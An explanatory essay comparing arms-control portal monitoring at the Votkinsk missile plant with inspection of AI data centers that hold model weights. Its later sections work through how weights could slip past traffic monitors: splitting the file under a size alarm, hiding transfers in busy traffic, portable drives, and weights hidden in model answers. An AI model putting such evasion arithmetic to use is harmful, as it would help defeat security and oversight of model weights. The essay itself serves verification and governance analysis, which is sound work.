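In October 2009 the United States and Russia agreed on how to close the post at Votkinsk, where inspectors had watched the factory gate for more than 21 years. The agreement, in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), required the American team to leave by the day START expired that December and returned the team's buildings to Russia.

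### Beyond the gate

The official history of the first three years records no banned missile at either gate. As with declared nuclear plants, a clean record at the gates provides little evidence about secret sites. If SS-20s had been assembled at another factory, inspectors at Votkinsk could not have known, and satellites and spies would have had to find them.

The inspectors also could not check missiles that had left the factory before they arrived. West Germany and several Warsaw Pact countries had their own short-range missiles, which they destroyed between 1991 and 2002. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that nobody verified their destruction under the INF system. Some of the missiles were SS-23s, a banned type assembled at Votkinsk.

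The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 over its accusation that Russia had violated it with a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Votkinsk assembled ballistic missiles, so even a permanent inspection post there would probably have missed the cruise missile.

### A gate for a data center

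Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because both sides knew the factory, it had one way out, and the banned object was too big to hide. Reciprocity also helped, because it gave each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. Soviet officials often raised the treatment of their own inspectors in Utah. Two governments could copy the reciprocal arrangement at data centers, but the physical conditions there are much less favorable.

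| | Votkinsk | Data center that holds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ways out | One road and one rail line | A few network links, every door, and any hidden cable or antenna |
| Smallest load worth checking | A vehicle 14 meters long | None |
| If the cargo leaves in pieces | Someone must assemble it at another plant | Software joins the pieces |
| How to recognize the banned cargo | The length of one stage | No outward sign if the file is encrypted |
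| Result of one missed departure | One missile | Any number of copies |

Inspection at Votkinsk was practical mainly because the size limit let inspectors ignore nearly everything that left. A size limit doesn't work for a file, because a thief can split it up. If an alarm went off at any transfer above 1 gigabyte, a thief could cut the 2-terabyte model into slightly more than 2,000 pieces, send one an hour, and finish in about 12 weeks.

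Inspectors could instead measure the total data leaving the site. A thief who spread the file over 90 days would add 22 gigabytes a day. The busy site with 50,000 chips sends customers more than 13 terabytes a day, so the addition would be less than 0.2 percent of its traffic, and ordinary variation would hide it. The same 22 gigabytes would be obvious at a site that only trains models and normally sends out a few gigabytes of records a day, so portal monitoring suits such a site best.

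The meters would miss a drive in an employee's pocket. The weights may also leave from another of the developer's sites, so inspectors would need a post at every site that holds a copy. Staffing 200 sites with teams of 30, as at Votkinsk, would take 6,000 inspectors, more than 20 times as many as the IAEA had in 2021.

The rule for broken equipment would also need to change. If CargoScan failed through no fault of the Soviet side and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without an image. In four hours, a link of 10 gigabits a second can carry nine copies of the 2-terabyte file, so a data center's link would have to close as soon as the meter failed, interrupting service for its customers. A dispute like the one in March 1990 would also be more expensive for a data center than for a missile factory, which can keep working while one railcar is held back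 for a week.

No agreement yet gives inspectors such rights at a data center, but the nearest equivalents to those at Votkinsk would be these:

- The operator declares every outgoing link, and inspectors patrol for undeclared cables and antennas.
- Inspectors install their own meters just outside the site. The operator examines the meters first, as the Soviet side could examine American equipment, to make sure that they do nothing else.
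- Traffic above an agreed total stays blocked until the operator shows what it is.
- A few times a year, inspectors choose recorded transfers for decryption and examination on a sealed machine. Repeating a sample of the model's answers, as in the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, could replace some of these openings.
- Storage drives never leave. Staff destroy old ones on site while inspectors watch.
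- A resident team from each country works at the other's sites.

The third right is the hardest to transfer to AI. A Soviet official could open a crate to prove that it held no missile, but an operator who decrypts a customer's data exposes that customer's secrets. Even then, inspectors could still miss weights hidden inside innocent-looking answers.

Inspectors at the same gate could check chips much more reliably. The 32,000 chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP fill 4,000 servers, with eight chips in each. The servers weigh about 130 kilograms each, or some 520 tonnes in total, and a resident team could count them in and out by serial number.
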